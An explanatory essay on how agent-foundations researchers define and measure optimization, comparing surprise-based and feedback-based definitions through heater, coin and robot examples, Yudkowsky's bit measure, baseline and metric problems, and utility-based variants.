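# Surprise-based and feedback-based definitions of optimization, and what counts as an optimizer

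## What does it mean to call something an optimizer?

An optimizer, in the loosest sense, is something that pushes the world toward some outcomes and away from others. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) begins with two narrower uses of the word. In computer science, an optimization algorithm is a program that finds the input that gives some function its lowest or highest value. In engineering, people optimize a nail factory when they get more nails out of it for the same cost. Agent foundations, the branch of AI safety research that tries to say precisely what agents and goals are, needs a definition broad enough to cover both of these, along with humans, chess programs and natural selection. Researchers in the field have proposed several, and the choice between them can affect whether even a heater on a timer counts as an optimizer.

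The question of what counts as an optimizer came up in August 2020 between Gordon Seidoh Worley and Abram Demski, who both write on the theory of agents. They were writing on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this work appears. Kaj_Sotala (2020), in *nostalgebraist: Recursive Goodhart's Law*, had linked to an essay on Goodhart's law, roughly the tendency of a measure to stop reflecting what people want once they try hard to improve it. Demski commented that many intelligent processes are not best understood as optimization. Another commenter, Dagon, asked for examples of such processes, having assumed that feedback mechanisms, evolution and the standard decision theories were all optimizers. Demski gave logic and Bayesian updating, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, which responds proportionately rather than maximizing anything. He thought even machine learning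 was only partly optimization, because training lowers a number that stands in for the actual aim, a system that does well on new cases.

Worley replied that it depends on how broadly one wants to use the word. He preferred a broad use, in which optimization is whatever makes the world more likely to be one way than another. He was willing to exclude logic and Bayesian updating because they operate on descriptions of the world rather than on the world itself. Demski answered that just about anything meets this definition, which seems right. A rug makes a room more likely to be warm, and if that makes the rug an optimizer, the word no longer distinguishes some things from others.

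When asked to be more precise, Worley wrote that "anytime there is a feedback loop there is optimization." Demski thought this was better but still not what people generally mean by optimization. One of his objections was an imagined agent that steers toward a distant goal by a hardwired rule, without a suitable feedback loop. Such an agent would still count as an optimizer under the definition of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong, because it makes the world end up "surprisingly high in the metric." Worley replied that he was happy to count all of Demski's cases as optimization, and that his first, informal phrasing perhaps came closer to what he had in mind. Demski had already objected to that phrasing, so their disagreement remained largely unresolved.

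Under the surprise-based definition, a system optimizes to the degree that outcomes rank higher on some metric than we would expect without optimization. Under the feedback-based definition, a system optimizes if its effects return to it as signals that change what it does next.

Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the surprise-based definition in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), twelve years before the exchange. He proposed measuring how well a mind hits its targets by how small the target is within the space of possible outcomes. LessWrong's current reference entry, *Optimization*, which Yudkowsky last edited in May 2026, puts it a little differently. It describes optimization as a viewpoint that people take on a process when they can easily predict its result by supposing that something forced the result toward a target. The entry adds that an optimization process gets to improbable states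 "by searching for actions and plans," which is a claim about mechanism that goes beyond the idea of a surprising outcome. Demski's imagined agent, which follows a hardwired rule, passes the test of surprise whether or not it searches for anything.

### The basic terms, in one heated room

Both definitions rest on a handful of terms, and a room with an electric heater on a winter night is enough to introduce them.

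The state of the room is everything about it at one moment that affects what happens next, including the temperature of the air and walls, whether the heater is on, and whether the window is open. An outcome is the state at a chosen time, such as seven in the morning. Only the air temperature at that time matters here.

A metric ranks outcomes from worse to better. If the metric is closeness to 20 degrees Celsius, then 19 degrees ranks above 15 and ties with 21. *Order-theoretic optimization*, a wiki page by the research group Dovetail, gives the two properties that make such a ranking an order: one can compare any two different states, and if a ranks below b and b below c, then a ranks below c. The ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another, and nothing in the room has to represent it. Alex Altair (2023), in *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, avoids the common phrase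 "preference ordering" because it suggests an agent with the preference in its mind. His example is a set of space probes that land in a crater and roll to the bottom. One can rank their positions by depth even though no probe contains a ranking.

The baseline is the probability distribution over outcomes that we assume would hold without optimization. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) uses a default distribution, which a person choosing among actions can interpret as their beliefs about the outcome if they do nothing. For the room, the natural default is a night with the heater off. Suppose the chance of a temperature between 19 and 21 degrees on such a night is one in sixteen. Each bit of optimization power represents one halving of the baseline probability of an outcome at least as good as the one achieved, so a reading of 19 counts as four bits.

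A feedback loop needs none of this apparatus. Suppose the heater is connected to a thermostat. When the sensor registers 17 degrees, the switch closes and the heater warms the air until the sensor opens the switch again. The device changes the temperature, which in turn changes what the device does. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) breaks a thermostat down this way, into a sensor, an actuator (the part that acts on the world, here the heater) and a policy of correcting whatever the sensor registers as off. This is negative feedback, because the loop shrinks the gap between the temperature and a reference value, here 20 degrees. If the switch were connected backwards, the heater would come on when the room was too warm. Above 20 degrees, warming would then cause more heating, and the temperature would climb until the heater could raise it no further. This is positive feedback, because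 the loop amplifies a change in the direction it already has.

Finally, someone might replace the thermostat with a timer that runs the heater from four to seven every morning. The thermostat worked closed-loop, but the heater now works open-loop, because nothing measures the temperature it is changing. In the comments on Kaj_Sotala's post, Shmi described the pursuit of a bad measure as "basically open-loop optimization" and compared it to an amplifier with very high gain and no feedback circuit, whose output goes straight to its limit. Whether a person accepts the phrase "open-loop optimization" helps show what they mean by "optimization". Under the surprise-based definition, open-loop optimization is ordinary, but if optimization just is feedback, the phrase contradicts itself.

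The room also shows how much the two definitions can differ. Suppose that whoever set the timer knew the local winters well, and the room is at 19 degrees on most mornings. That is surprisingly good compared with the heater-off baseline, so the timed heater optimizes on the surprise-based definition, but it has no loop, so it does not optimize on the feedback-based one. A thermostat in a mild week gives the opposite result. The room would have stayed at 20 degrees anyway, so the temperature is almost entirely unsurprising, but the loop is intact and ready to act. The thermostat with the crossed connection is harder to classify. It does badly if the metric is closeness to 20 degrees and very well if hotter is always better, but it is a feedback loop in both cases. The surprise-based definition can't be applied until someone supplies a metric. Worley's formula doesn't include one, although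 a negative feedback loop has one in its reference value.

### Whether, how much, and which part

Some of the disagreement comes from conflating three questions: whether optimization is happening, how much of it there is, and which part of the system is doing it.

Altair says optimization occurs when the state of a system improves over time by some criterion, and a ranking of states is enough to establish this. If the criterion is closeness to 20 degrees, the room's state improves when it goes from 12 degrees to 19. Measuring how much optimization occurred also requires probabilities and care about what would have happened otherwise. The test for whether optimization occurs is very permissive, and a room that warms up because the sun has risen passes it. Altair accepts such consequences, since he also counts the probes in his crater example as optimizing systems, and he treats agents as a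 special and more dangerous kind of optimizer.

Yudkowsky's measure, by contrast, gives an amount of optimization and does not by itself separate optimizers from everything else. In Altair's version of the arithmetic, an outcome exactly in the middle of the baseline distribution scores one bit, even though nothing has pushed it anywhere. To classify something as an optimizer, one has to choose a cutoff. The feedback-based definition has the reverse limitation. A thermostat that keeps a room within half a degree of its setting and one that lets it drift by five degrees both close a feedback loop, and the bare definition does not rank them. So when Demski compared Yudkowsky's definition with Worley's, he was comparing a measure of degree with a yes-or-no test. I do not think this difference saves Worley's definition, because an agent that reliably brought about some wildly improbable future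 would clear any reasonable cutoff. But it does mean that neither definition can simply replace the other.

It is harder to say which part is doing the optimizing. In the heated room, it could be the thermostat, the heater, or the person who turned the dial to 20. Flint argues that such questions often have no answer. He proposes looking at an optimizing system, which is a whole physical system that moves from a broad set of states to a small target set despite perturbations (changes imposed from outside while the system runs). The air, the thermostat and the heater would all be part of it.

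Flint allows that some optimizing systems can be divided into an engine and an object, a property he calls duality. His example is a robot that moves a vase. The robot puts the vase back on course if someone pushes it, but a small change to the robot's circuits may stop the process. A heated room also has this property, since it recovers from a draught but not from a cut wire. A tree, by contrast, keeps growing toward its full size after someone cuts off a branch, but no part of it is related to the rest as the robot is to the vase. Flint argues that even the DNA, which stays the same throughout the tree's life, is not the engine. Every cell has its own copy, so damage to a few copies hardly affects growth, and DNA does nothing without the machinery of the cell and the water and energy that the whole tree collects.

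Flint makes the same reply to a puzzle from Daniel Filan, who asked whether a man's liver is an optimizer for his bank balance, given that he would earn nothing without it. In Flint's view, the man and the economy around him together form an optimizing system, and the liver is a necessary part of it. Asking whether the liver does the optimizing is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. This reply is persuasive in the liver's case, but less satisfying when someone has a practical reason to ask which part does the optimizing, such as wanting to turn the heating off. Duality can help there, because the person can look for the part where a small change stops the whole system.

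### Why the definition matters

Suppose someone opens the window in each room at midnight. The timed heater comes on at four, runs for its three hours and leaves the room cold. The thermostat keeps its heater on for longer, and if the heater is strong enough the room is at 20 degrees by morning. The two rooms might have had identical records until that night. Anyone who had called both heaters optimizers because of those records, and had inferred that both would keep producing a warm room, would have been wrong about the timed heater. The main practical use of the concept is to make this kind of prediction. People who call a system an optimizer usually expect it to keep pushing toward its outcome when conditions change, and a definition is good for this purpose to the extent that it picks out the systems that will.

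Chess programs are the standard illustration. *Optimization* notes that a person playing against the program Stockfish can predict that he will lose much more easily than he can predict the program's next move, even without knowing what he will play himself. By contrast, the way to predict where a ball on a rugged mountainside will end up is to follow the slope step by step until the ball gets stuck in a pit, and assuming that it is heading for the bottom of the mountain doesn't help.

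A definition can also be too strict for its purpose. Demski considers the view that a thing optimizes only if it runs an optimization algorithm. This view has the advantage of excluding bottle caps, which keep water in a bottle but pose no danger. However, he points out that it also excludes much more powerful things, such as something like a plant. For people who work on AI safety, making the definition too strict is the more serious mistake. *Defining optimization*, another page of Dovetail's wiki, traces the danger of powerful AI systems to their ability to optimize their environment strongly, and Altair gives much the same reason for working on the foundations.

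The field does not yet have an accepted formal definition of optimization. According to *Defining optimization*, people tend to feel that they can recognize an optimizing system, but have found it hard to say what they are recognizing. One obstacle is that a person can declare afterwards that whatever a system did was its target, which would make every system a perfect optimizer. Dovetail does not regard this trick as a serious threat, but expects a good definition to make clear what is wrong with it. The group also warns that a definition might settle in principle whether a system optimizes without giving an observer a practical way to find out. It therefore looks separately for methods that would work on real systems, by approximation if necessary, and that might also show how strong and robust the optimization is and what it targets.

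## How can optimization be measured by how surprising an outcome is?

Yudkowsky's measure needs a ranking of outcomes, a baseline distribution over them, and the outcome that actually occurred. The calculation in *Measuring Optimization Power* begins by collecting every outcome that ranks at least as high as the actual one. The next step is to add up the baseline probability of all of them, or to integrate it if outcomes vary continuously, as temperatures do. The last step is to take the base-2 logarithm of that total and reverse its sign:

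OP(x) = −log₂ P(outcome at least as good as x)

Here x is the actual outcome, P is the baseline probability, and OP is the optimization power in bits. Yudkowsky's simplest version divides the number of outcomes at least as good as x by the total number of outcomes, which treats every outcome as equally likely. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* includes the baseline explicitly in the formula, so the formula also works when some outcomes are more likely than others.

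The words "at least as good" matter because an outcome can be improbable without being good. Any particular sequence of thirty coin flips has a probability of about one in a billion, so a formula based on the probability of the exact outcome would give every sequence 30 bits. If the formula instead counts outcomes at least as good, and more heads is better, thirty heads still scores 30 bits because no other sequence is as good. A sequence with fifteen heads scores only about 0.8 bits, because more than half of all sequences do at least as well.

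Yudkowsky used a logarithm because the probabilities are often extremely small. Someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. On the logarithmic scale, one chance in a million is about 20 bits. He didn't expect anyone to calculate exact scores for most real problems, and he thought of the formula as a standard that practical methods could approximate.

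### Eight equally likely outcomes

Suppose there are eight possible outcomes, all equally likely at baseline, and no two of them tie.

| Outcome achieved | Baseline probability of doing at least as well | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1/8 | 3.00 |
| Second | 2/8 | 2.00 |
| Third | 3/8 | 1.42 |
| Fourth | 4/8 | 1.00 |
| Fifth | 5/8 | 0.68 |
| Sixth | 6/8 | 0.42 |
| Seventh | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| Worst | 8/8 | 0.00 |

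No score is negative, so bad luck can't cancel out good luck. If chance alone picks the outcome, the average score is the sum of the last column divided by eight, or about 1.09 bits. The average rises with more outcomes and approaches 1.44 bits when they form a continuum. With eight outcomes, one good result is therefore weak evidence of an optimizer, since chance produces a score of at least 2 bits one time in four and the full 3 bits one time in eight. The probability that chance alone produces b bits or more is at most 2⁻ᵇ. A score of 20 bits is therefore hard to attribute to luck, although something other than an optimizer might still explain it.

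The scores depend only on how the outcomes are ranked. The 2012 LessWrong post *How to measure optimisation power* objects that they measure how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. An AI's solution could be ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, and such an AI would be nothing to fear. One commenter replied that in such a case the problem leaves little room for improvement. If half of all solutions have a value of at least 0.99 out of 1, a single bit is enough to reach that level, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. This is a fair description of the problem, but the number of bits still doesn't indicate how much anyone has gained.

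*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to include the size of the gain by measuring each outcome's utility, a number for how good it is, relative to the worst outcome. The resulting score is also flawed, because adding a terrible outcome to the list changes the score even if that outcome has no chance of happening.

### From outcomes to actions

Someone choosing an action usually knows only how likely it makes each outcome. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore defines the optimization power of an action as the average score of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities if one takes the action:

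OP(a) = Σ pₐ(x) · OP(x)

In the eight-outcome case, an action with an even chance of the best and the worst outcome has an expected score of 1.5 bits, while an action certain to bring about the third-best outcome scores 1.42. Doing nothing has an expected score of 1.09 bits, which is more than the 1 bit for guaranteeing the fourth-best outcome, even though fourth place is slightly better than the average rank that chance would give. Expected scores favor long shots because the logarithm makes the score rise steeply near the top of the ranking. Whether the gamble is a better choice than the certain third-best outcome depends on how much better the best outcome is than the third, which a ranking doesn't show.

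To measure optimization in plans, Yudkowsky assumes that the observer knows or can infer a utility function, and so can calculate each plan's expected utility. The observer then works out what fraction of all possible plans have at least as high an expected utility as the chosen one. This is the original calculation with plans in place of outcomes. It depends on the observer having good probabilities, as Yudkowsky points out in an earlier post, *Optimization* (2008). A planner who understands the situation better than the observer may choose a plan that looks mediocre to the observer, who will then underestimate the planner. The main sign of this is that the planner's results are consistently better than the observer expected.

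A system's score can also depend on how many times it acts. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined a machine that always solves a puzzle with eight states, which scores 3 bits. If it solves the puzzle twice, it scores 6 bits, because scores for independent tasks add up, provided that a pair of results counts as at least as good as another only if it is at least as good on both tasks. The commenter found it strange that a machine should become more powerful by being used again, and suggested calling the score of what the machine actually did "optimization pressure exerted" and its expected score "optimization power".

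A machine's average score over a few runs can differ from its expected score. Suppose a second machine reaches the second-best state twice and the best state once, for a total of 7 bits, or 2⅓ per run. If it actually reaches the best state 99.99 percent of the time, its expected score is almost 3 bits and the three runs were unlucky. Totals should also be compared with chance, because ten runs with eight possible outcomes each would add up to about 11 bits on average even without an optimizer.

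### The link to entropy

Yudkowsky also interprets the score as a kind of entropy. Entropy here is the amount of uncertainty about which state a system is in, so a system with eight equally likely states has 3 bits of entropy. A process that confines the system to its two best states, without favoring either, leaves 1 bit. It removes 2 bits, which is also the score of the second-best outcome. In general, when outcomes are equally likely at baseline, an outcome's score is how much entropy falls when the system is confined to outcomes at least that good. But a process that always produced the worst outcome would remove all 3 bits and still score zero. The reduction has to favor higher-ranked outcomes, which is why Yudkowsky speaks of negentropy (negative entropy) "relative to a preference ordering."

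Yudkowsky's example is a switch that must be set to 1 for the world to survive. Nobody knows whether it is set to 0 or 1. Someone then forces it to 1, whatever its earlier position. The baseline probability of this outcome was one half, so it scores 1 bit, and the switch has lost one bit of entropy. Under the second law of thermodynamics, that bit can't simply disappear. Two different starting positions now lead to the same final one, so the difference between them has to end up somewhere else, for instance in a photon of waste heat emitted into space. The total physical entropy hasn't gone down. But the person cares a great deal about the switch and not at all about the photon, so the world has become more orderly relative to those preferences, which is more or less what Yudkowsky thinks life consists of.

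Optimization works only because people are indifferent to most physical details. If someone's preferences were too disordered to separate the variables worth controlling from everything else, they would have nowhere harmless to put the disorder, and Yudkowsky concludes that they couldn't optimize. One commenter wondered whether another mind might see only the photon and conclude that a photon maximizer had hit the switch by accident. Order increases only relative to a metric, and which metric to use is a separate dispute.

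### Power and effort

The switch also shows that a score doesn't measure what is at stake, since saving the world scores just one bit. Another commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* described an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin won't come up heads on its next flip. The AI vaporizes the coin, then builds a structure around a star to power endless checks that the coin is gone. It still scores at most about 1 bit, because the coin had an even chance of satisfying the AI anyway.

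The formula has no term for the mechanism that produced the outcome, the number of attempts, the resources each one used, or whether the system represents the ranking internally. Many of the objections in the comments amount to saying that one of these is missing.

A commenter named David compared two programs that search landscapes where higher points are better. One climbs a landscape with a single hill, while the other finds the highest peak in a landscape with many. If the landscapes are the same size and the two summits are equally rare, the programs get the same score, though the second seems more powerful. Yudkowsky answered that David was trying to measure effort, and that a landscape that is easy for one mind to search can be too difficult for another. Someone had recently written a program that provably plays checkers correctly from the opening position, and Yudkowsky argued that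 David's reasoning led to the absurd conclusion that checkers no longer required any optimization. Yudkowsky counted this program as the most powerful possible optimizer for that game.

David then suggested averaging a program's score over a class of landscapes, where a simple hill climber would often get stuck on a minor peak. This seems a sensible way to compare programs, but it measures a program's performance on a set of tests, whereas Yudkowsky's formula applies to a single outcome.

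The most awkward case came from a commenter whom Yudkowsky addresses as Toby. In his example, a program has to output ten million bits. In the first task, no two neighboring bits may differ, so the only solutions are all zeros and all ones, and either one scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second task, the bits must form a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Toby supposed that the second task has millions of times as many solutions, so it scores lower, even though a song is much harder to produce and the first task takes only a few lines of code. A solution set a million times larger lowers the score by only about twenty bits out of ten million, but the harder task still gets the lower score.

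Yudkowsky replied that the first task (he calls it the "alternating-bits problem," although its solutions don't alternate) looks easy because people think of the short program without noticing any effort. It would be the harder of the two for someone who tried strings at random and learned only whether each one passed or failed. He thought that impressiveness is a more complicated notion that one should build from optimization power. When Toby raised the case again under Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), another commenter pointed out that the random search had changed the problem. If the searcher got a graded score after each attempt and could learn from it, the string would again be much easier than the song. Both seem right, since difficulty depends on what the searcher knows and what feedback it gets. That is a good reason to keep difficulty out of a measure of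 outcomes, and also a reason not to read a high score as a sign of ability.

The discussion under *How to measure optimisation power* contains a similar example. It compares subtraction with finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, a task for which nobody knows a generally efficient method. If the tasks are set up so that a random guess has the same chance of success in each, a pocket calculator scores as well as a machine that solves the second task. A commenter there also objected that exhaustive search, which tries everything, gets the highest possible score if its resources are unlimited. Another participant answered that a searcher that runs out of time achieves nothing and scores zero, so the score applies to a particular system with its hardware and power supply, not to an abstract algorithm. That answers the objection, but two systems that both finish in time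 still get the same score even if one took a second and the other took a year.

A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* distinguished power from effort. Power is what someone observes from outside, regardless of how a mind searches. Effort depends on the search method, and is something like the number of rounds multiplied by the resources each one uses.

In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky suggests measuring intelligence by dividing optimization power by the resources used. By this measure evolution is stupid by human standards, even though humans can't yet build a butterfly, because human engineers use far less time and material. The economist Robin Hanson objected that the division makes little sense, and in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* Yudkowsky largely agrees. If one mind achieves 40 bits of optimization with a trillion computing operations and another achieves 80 bits with two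 trillion, the ratio is the same, but he guesses that the second mind is better designed. He calls the division "handwaving" and allows that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it performs better with the same resources.

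## Surprising compared with what?

Yudkowsky's formula requires the observer to choose a baseline and a metric, and the same outcome can score zero bits or many depending on those choices.

### The baseline

Garrett Baker objected to the baseline in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 post by Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel. He argued that if optimization is defined by surprise, learning how a system works should make it less of an optimizer. A programmer who writes an optimization algorithm knows where it will end up, so it would not be an optimizer to her.

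Altair replied that Baker had the wrong surprise in mind, and that the definition uses how surprising the outcome would be if no optimization process were present. An observer can estimate this even when she is certain that one is present. The outcome stops being surprising once she takes the optimizer into account, but the formula doesn't use that probability. Another participant gave the example of a robot that tidies rooms. Its builder thinks the room would have a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot. The robot tidies it and scores 11 bits, however well the builder understands the robot. If he becomes more confident that the room would have stayed untidy without it, the score goes up.

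Baker answered that nothing would be an optimizer to someone who knew everything, but this doesn't quite follow. Someone who knew exactly what would have happened without the robot would give a tidy room a baseline probability of either one or zero. The robot would then score zero bits if the room was going to be tidy anyway, and infinitely many if it wasn't. With complete knowledge, the score therefore shows only whether the robot improved on what would have happened. A score between those extremes requires chance or ignorance. The participant with the robot suggested that anyone who dislikes imaginary alternatives could run a controlled experiment, testing the same messy room once with the robot and once without it. But one pair of trials shows only whether the robot made a difference. To estimate a probability, the experimenter needs many rooms and has to decide which to include.

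Baker also found it odd to define a thing by how well the hypothesis that it exists predicts the world, since nobody would define an atom that way. Altair answered by separating the measure from the definition. One can use length to measure how much of an object there is, but "object" doesn't mean "a thing with length". Similarly, he defines optimization as a system's state moving up an ordering, and uses Yudkowsky's bits to measure how much of it occurs.

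This makes the definition independent of anyone's beliefs, but it also removes surprise from it. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024), from the AI Safety Camp research program, describes two gases that start in separate halves of a container and mix. If the ordering ranks higher entropy first, the gases are optimizing, although no part of them is responsible for it. Distinguishing a chess program from mixing gases by their results then requires relying on the measure, and therefore on the baseline.

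Another commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that the main difficulty is choosing the baseline. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, but if every possible state of the world counts equally, the taco gets the same score in both places. A baseline that makes tacos rarer in the desert corrects this, but choosing it requires knowing that they are rarer there. The commenter considered this nearly the same as knowing how hard a taco is to get, which the measure was supposed to determine. The commenter still expected a correct default distribution to exist, though it would depend partly on the world and partly on the observer's knowledge of it.

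The baseline also has to specify whose optimization is removed. Tacos are common in Berkeley because cooks make them. A baseline without any optimization would contain no cooks, and tacos would be as rare in Berkeley as in the desert. To get the intended answer in the taco example, the baseline has to leave out the hungry person but keep the restaurants.

A commenter on *Optimisation Measures* (2023), the sequel to MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's post, quoted the essay *Meaning and Agency* on this difficulty. The essay uses Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive. The natural baseline is a driver who turns at random. Yudkowsky can't get this baseline from his actual beliefs, because he expects to arrive whichever turns his friend takes. He would have to forget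 that his friend is pursuing a goal while keeping everything else he knows. The essay suggests that a general procedure for this would probably need some way of detecting agents, to know what to forget. If so, the surprise-based measure can only confirm that something is an optimizer after someone has picked it out.

Stuart Armstrong noticed a related problem in 2012. A complete description of an outcome includes whether the system exists in it, so to find the baseline probability of what the system achieved, an observer must treat a world with the system and a world without it as the same outcome. This is easy for a heater, because only the temperature matters, but when a system changes nearly everything, it may be unclear which world without it should count as the same outcome.

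*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* suggests using a reference agent, such as one that always does nothing, to set the baseline. The baseline is then how likely each state is at each moment with that agent in the environment. This makes the choice of baseline explicit, but it works only where an agent can be separated from its environment, which rules out the mixing gas and arguably evolution. "Doing nothing" can also be ambiguous. For a pilot in flight, it could mean letting go of the controls or holding them where they are.

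One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* thought that no measure could do without a baseline. The commenter imagined a list of outcomes in which the first is that the laws of physics continue to hold and the rest are a "zillion" ways of breaking them. If the measure just counts outcomes, anything that prefers the first one looks like an extremely strong optimizer. The commenter predicted that any measure without an explicit baseline would be equivalent to one that has a baseline, and would only seem objective.

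Another participant hoped to find an objective measure in Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a full description of a state. An ice cube has a shorter description than the same amount of liquid water, whatever anyone believes about it. Under this proposal, something optimizes a system when it makes the system's state less complex. The participant was still working out the mathematics. The proposal would have to account for a random password generator, which does what its owner wants by making the contents of a file more complex.

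### A metric invented afterwards

Suppose someone flips a coin thirty times and then chooses a metric that ranks the resulting sequence above all others. The coin now has a score of 30 bits. *Defining optimization* compares this trick to the argument that for any series of choices, there is some utility function that the choices maximize. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gave a milder version. If a ball rolling down a hill gets stuck in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one and ten times as often as in a small one, someone could assign the holes values that match those frequencies. But measuring how well the ball optimizes by values taken from its own behavior would be circular.

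The simplest remedy is to fix the metric in advance. *Measuring Optimization Power* introduces the subject with an observer who thinks he knows something about a mind's preferences and predicts that it will steer the world toward outcomes that rank higher on them. If he names his metric before the coins are flipped, random flips have only about a one-in-a-billion chance of scoring 30 bits on it. This works well for a chess program, whose aim everyone knows, but it helps little with an unfamiliar system whose preferences the observer is trying to discover.

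Such an observer can look for a metric afterwards if he corrects for the search. If he picks the best of N metrics, the probability that at least one of them scores b bits or more by chance is at most N · 2⁻ᵇ. He can therefore correct the score by subtracting log₂ N bits, which means subtracting 10 bits if he searched 1,024 metrics.

When there is no fixed list, he can penalize each metric for its complexity. He writes its description in a binary code in which no complete description is the beginning of another, and subtracts the description's length in bits from the score. The probability that chance achieves a net score of c bits or more on at least one metric is then at most 2⁻ᶜ. Describing a typical sequence of thirty flips takes about thirty bits, so the metric invented for it gains nothing. If the code describes "more heads is better" much more briefly, thirty heads in a row would keep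 most of its score. The penalty depends on the code, so he has to choose the code in advance as well.

This still leaves simple metrics that describe doing nothing. One participant in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* complained that everything has a utility function in some trivial sense, including a table whose utility function is to "just sit here being a table." The participant suggested counting only utility functions that always rank some of the still-possible futures above others. It isn't clear that this excludes the table, because a function that counts the days the table stays in place meets that condition. Comparing the table with the baseline excludes it more easily, because a table left alone would have stayed in place anyway and so scores about zero on that metric.

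### An easily satisfied agent

However capable an agent is, its score can't exceed that of its favorite outcome. The limit is about 1 bit for the agent that wants only to keep one coin from landing heads, and 1 bit for any agent that would be satisfied with half of all possible worlds.

The ceiling can also rise without the agent doing anything harder. In an example Armstrong took from Tim Tyler, an agent has to print a whole number and prefers smaller numbers, so it prints zero. If all numbers are equally likely at baseline, zero scores about 33 bits when the printer allows ten digits and about 66 when it allows twenty.

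Armstrong accepted some dependence on circumstances. An idiot king has more optimization power than a brilliant peasant, which he thought was right for a measure of how powerful a system actually is. He was more troubled by the comparison between a system whose goal is to write a brilliant sonnet and an otherwise identical one whose goal is to write it while embodied in the Andromeda galaxy. The second scores lower because it can't reach its goal, although it is plausibly more dangerous. He considered measuring what a system achieves while humans try to stop it, but a powerful system with a nearly impossible goal would still score low.

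A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* considered two identical agents, one with an easy task and the other with an impossible one, and concluded more generally that no single number can reflect both that the agents are equally capable and that only one of them succeeds. The commenter proposed comparing only agents with the same utility function. This restriction seems reasonable, and under it the one bit for the coin is little evidence of what the coin's owner could do with a different goal.

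### Utilities in place of rankings

Rankings also don't capture how much a gamble is worth. With eight equally likely outcomes, a gamble with an even chance of the best or the fourth-best has an expected score of 2 bits, the same as a guarantee of the second-best. In Armstrong's example, the best outcome is worth ten trillion and the rest are worth less than ten, so the gamble is far better than the guarantee. If the second-best outcome is instead worth ten trillion minus one, the guarantee is far better, but both options still score 2 bits.

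The obvious response is to use utilities. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that an agent whose choices between gambles meet some weak rationality conditions acts as if it maximized the average of a utility function. But the theorem doesn't fix the function's zero point or unit, which are arbitrary in the same way as those of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. A measure of optimization should therefore give the same result if someone multiplies every utility by ten or adds a hundred to each.

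A definition that Altair tentatively proposed in 2012 fails this test. *Optimisation Measures* adapts it to compare two distributions, dividing the gain in expected utility by the size of the default expected utility. An increase from 1 to 2 then scores 1. Adding 100 to every utility makes the same improvement an increase from 101 to 102, which scores less than 0.01.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* also examines a result by John Wentworth that connects utilities with codes. An efficient code for a probability distribution gives shorter descriptions to more likely states. Wentworth turns a utility function into a distribution by making each state's probability proportional to 2ᵘ, where u is the state's utility. States with higher utility then have shorter descriptions, and maximizing expected utility is the same as minimizing expected description length. If someone values houses, turning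 a pile of lumber into a house shortens the world's description in this code.

The lengths are in bits, but they don't measure optimization power. If one action has an expected utility of 5 and another of 3, the first saves 2 bits. Multiplying all the utilities by ten increases the saving to 20 bits, although the preferences are the same. Wentworth's result reinterprets expected utility, and the bits are units of utility.

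MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's own proposal avoids both problems by measuring utility from the worst outcome, w. The score of an outcome x depends on the share of default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as x:

OP(x) = −log₂ [ Σ p(y)(u(y) − u(w)) over outcomes y at least as good as x ÷ Σ p(y)(u(y) − u(w)) over all y ]

Adding a constant to every utility leaves the differences unchanged, and a change of unit cancels in the division. But an impossible outcome can still change the score. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. The best outcome accounts for four sevenths of the total and scores 0.81 bits. Now add an impossible fourth outcome with a utility of −1,000. The differences become 1,000, 1,003 and 1,004, so the best outcome's share falls to almost exactly one third and its score rises to 1.58 bits.

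By the formula both posts give, such an addition raises the score toward that of Yudkowsky's original measure, although both claim it can make the score arbitrarily low. The measure is still defective, because an impossible catastrophe makes the differences between the real outcomes negligible by comparison, and the utilities no longer have any effect.

A commenter suggested measuring utility from the status quo instead, so that someone who turns $1,000 into $1,000,000 gets more credit than someone who had the million all along. The reply was that the formula would then divide by zero, because the default distribution's average utility, measured from that same average, is zero.

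Another commenter recommended replacing bits with either the number of standard deviations by which utility exceeds the baseline average or the fraction of the possible improvement that the optimizer achieves, which is 1 at maximum utility. Neither measure depends on utility's zero point or unit. An impossible catastrophe doesn't affect either one, although an impossible paradise would lower the fraction. The coin agent still can't score above one standard deviation on the first measure or 1 on the second.

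### The impossibility result

*Optimisation Measures* asks whether any measure based on utilities could meet all reasonable requirements. The set of outcomes is finite, p is the default distribution over them, pₐ is the distribution that an action produces, and u is the utility function. The post lists six formal conditions on the score OP(p, pₐ, u):

1. Continuity: the score varies continuously with p, pₐ and u.
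2. Invariance under positive scaling: multiplying u by a positive number doesn't change the score.
3. Invariance under translation: adding a constant to u doesn't change the score.
4. Zero for unchanged expected utility: if pₐ and p have the same expected utility, the score is zero.
5. Strict monotonicity: an action with a higher expected utility has a higher score.
6. Convex-linearity: if chance decides between two actions, the score is the average of their scores, weighted by their probabilities.

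The post's seventh condition, an informal one, is that the measure should be "interesting and not weird." It should offer insights that are hard to get directly from utility functions, and it should be less fragile than the measure that depends on the worst outcome.

The theorem states that a measure satisfies the first six conditions if and only if it equals the expected value, under pₐ, of some version of u. This version has to represent the same preferences, have an average of zero under p, and depend continuously on p and on those preferences. In other words, the score must have the form

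OP(p, pₐ, u) = k · (Eₐ(u) − E₀(u))

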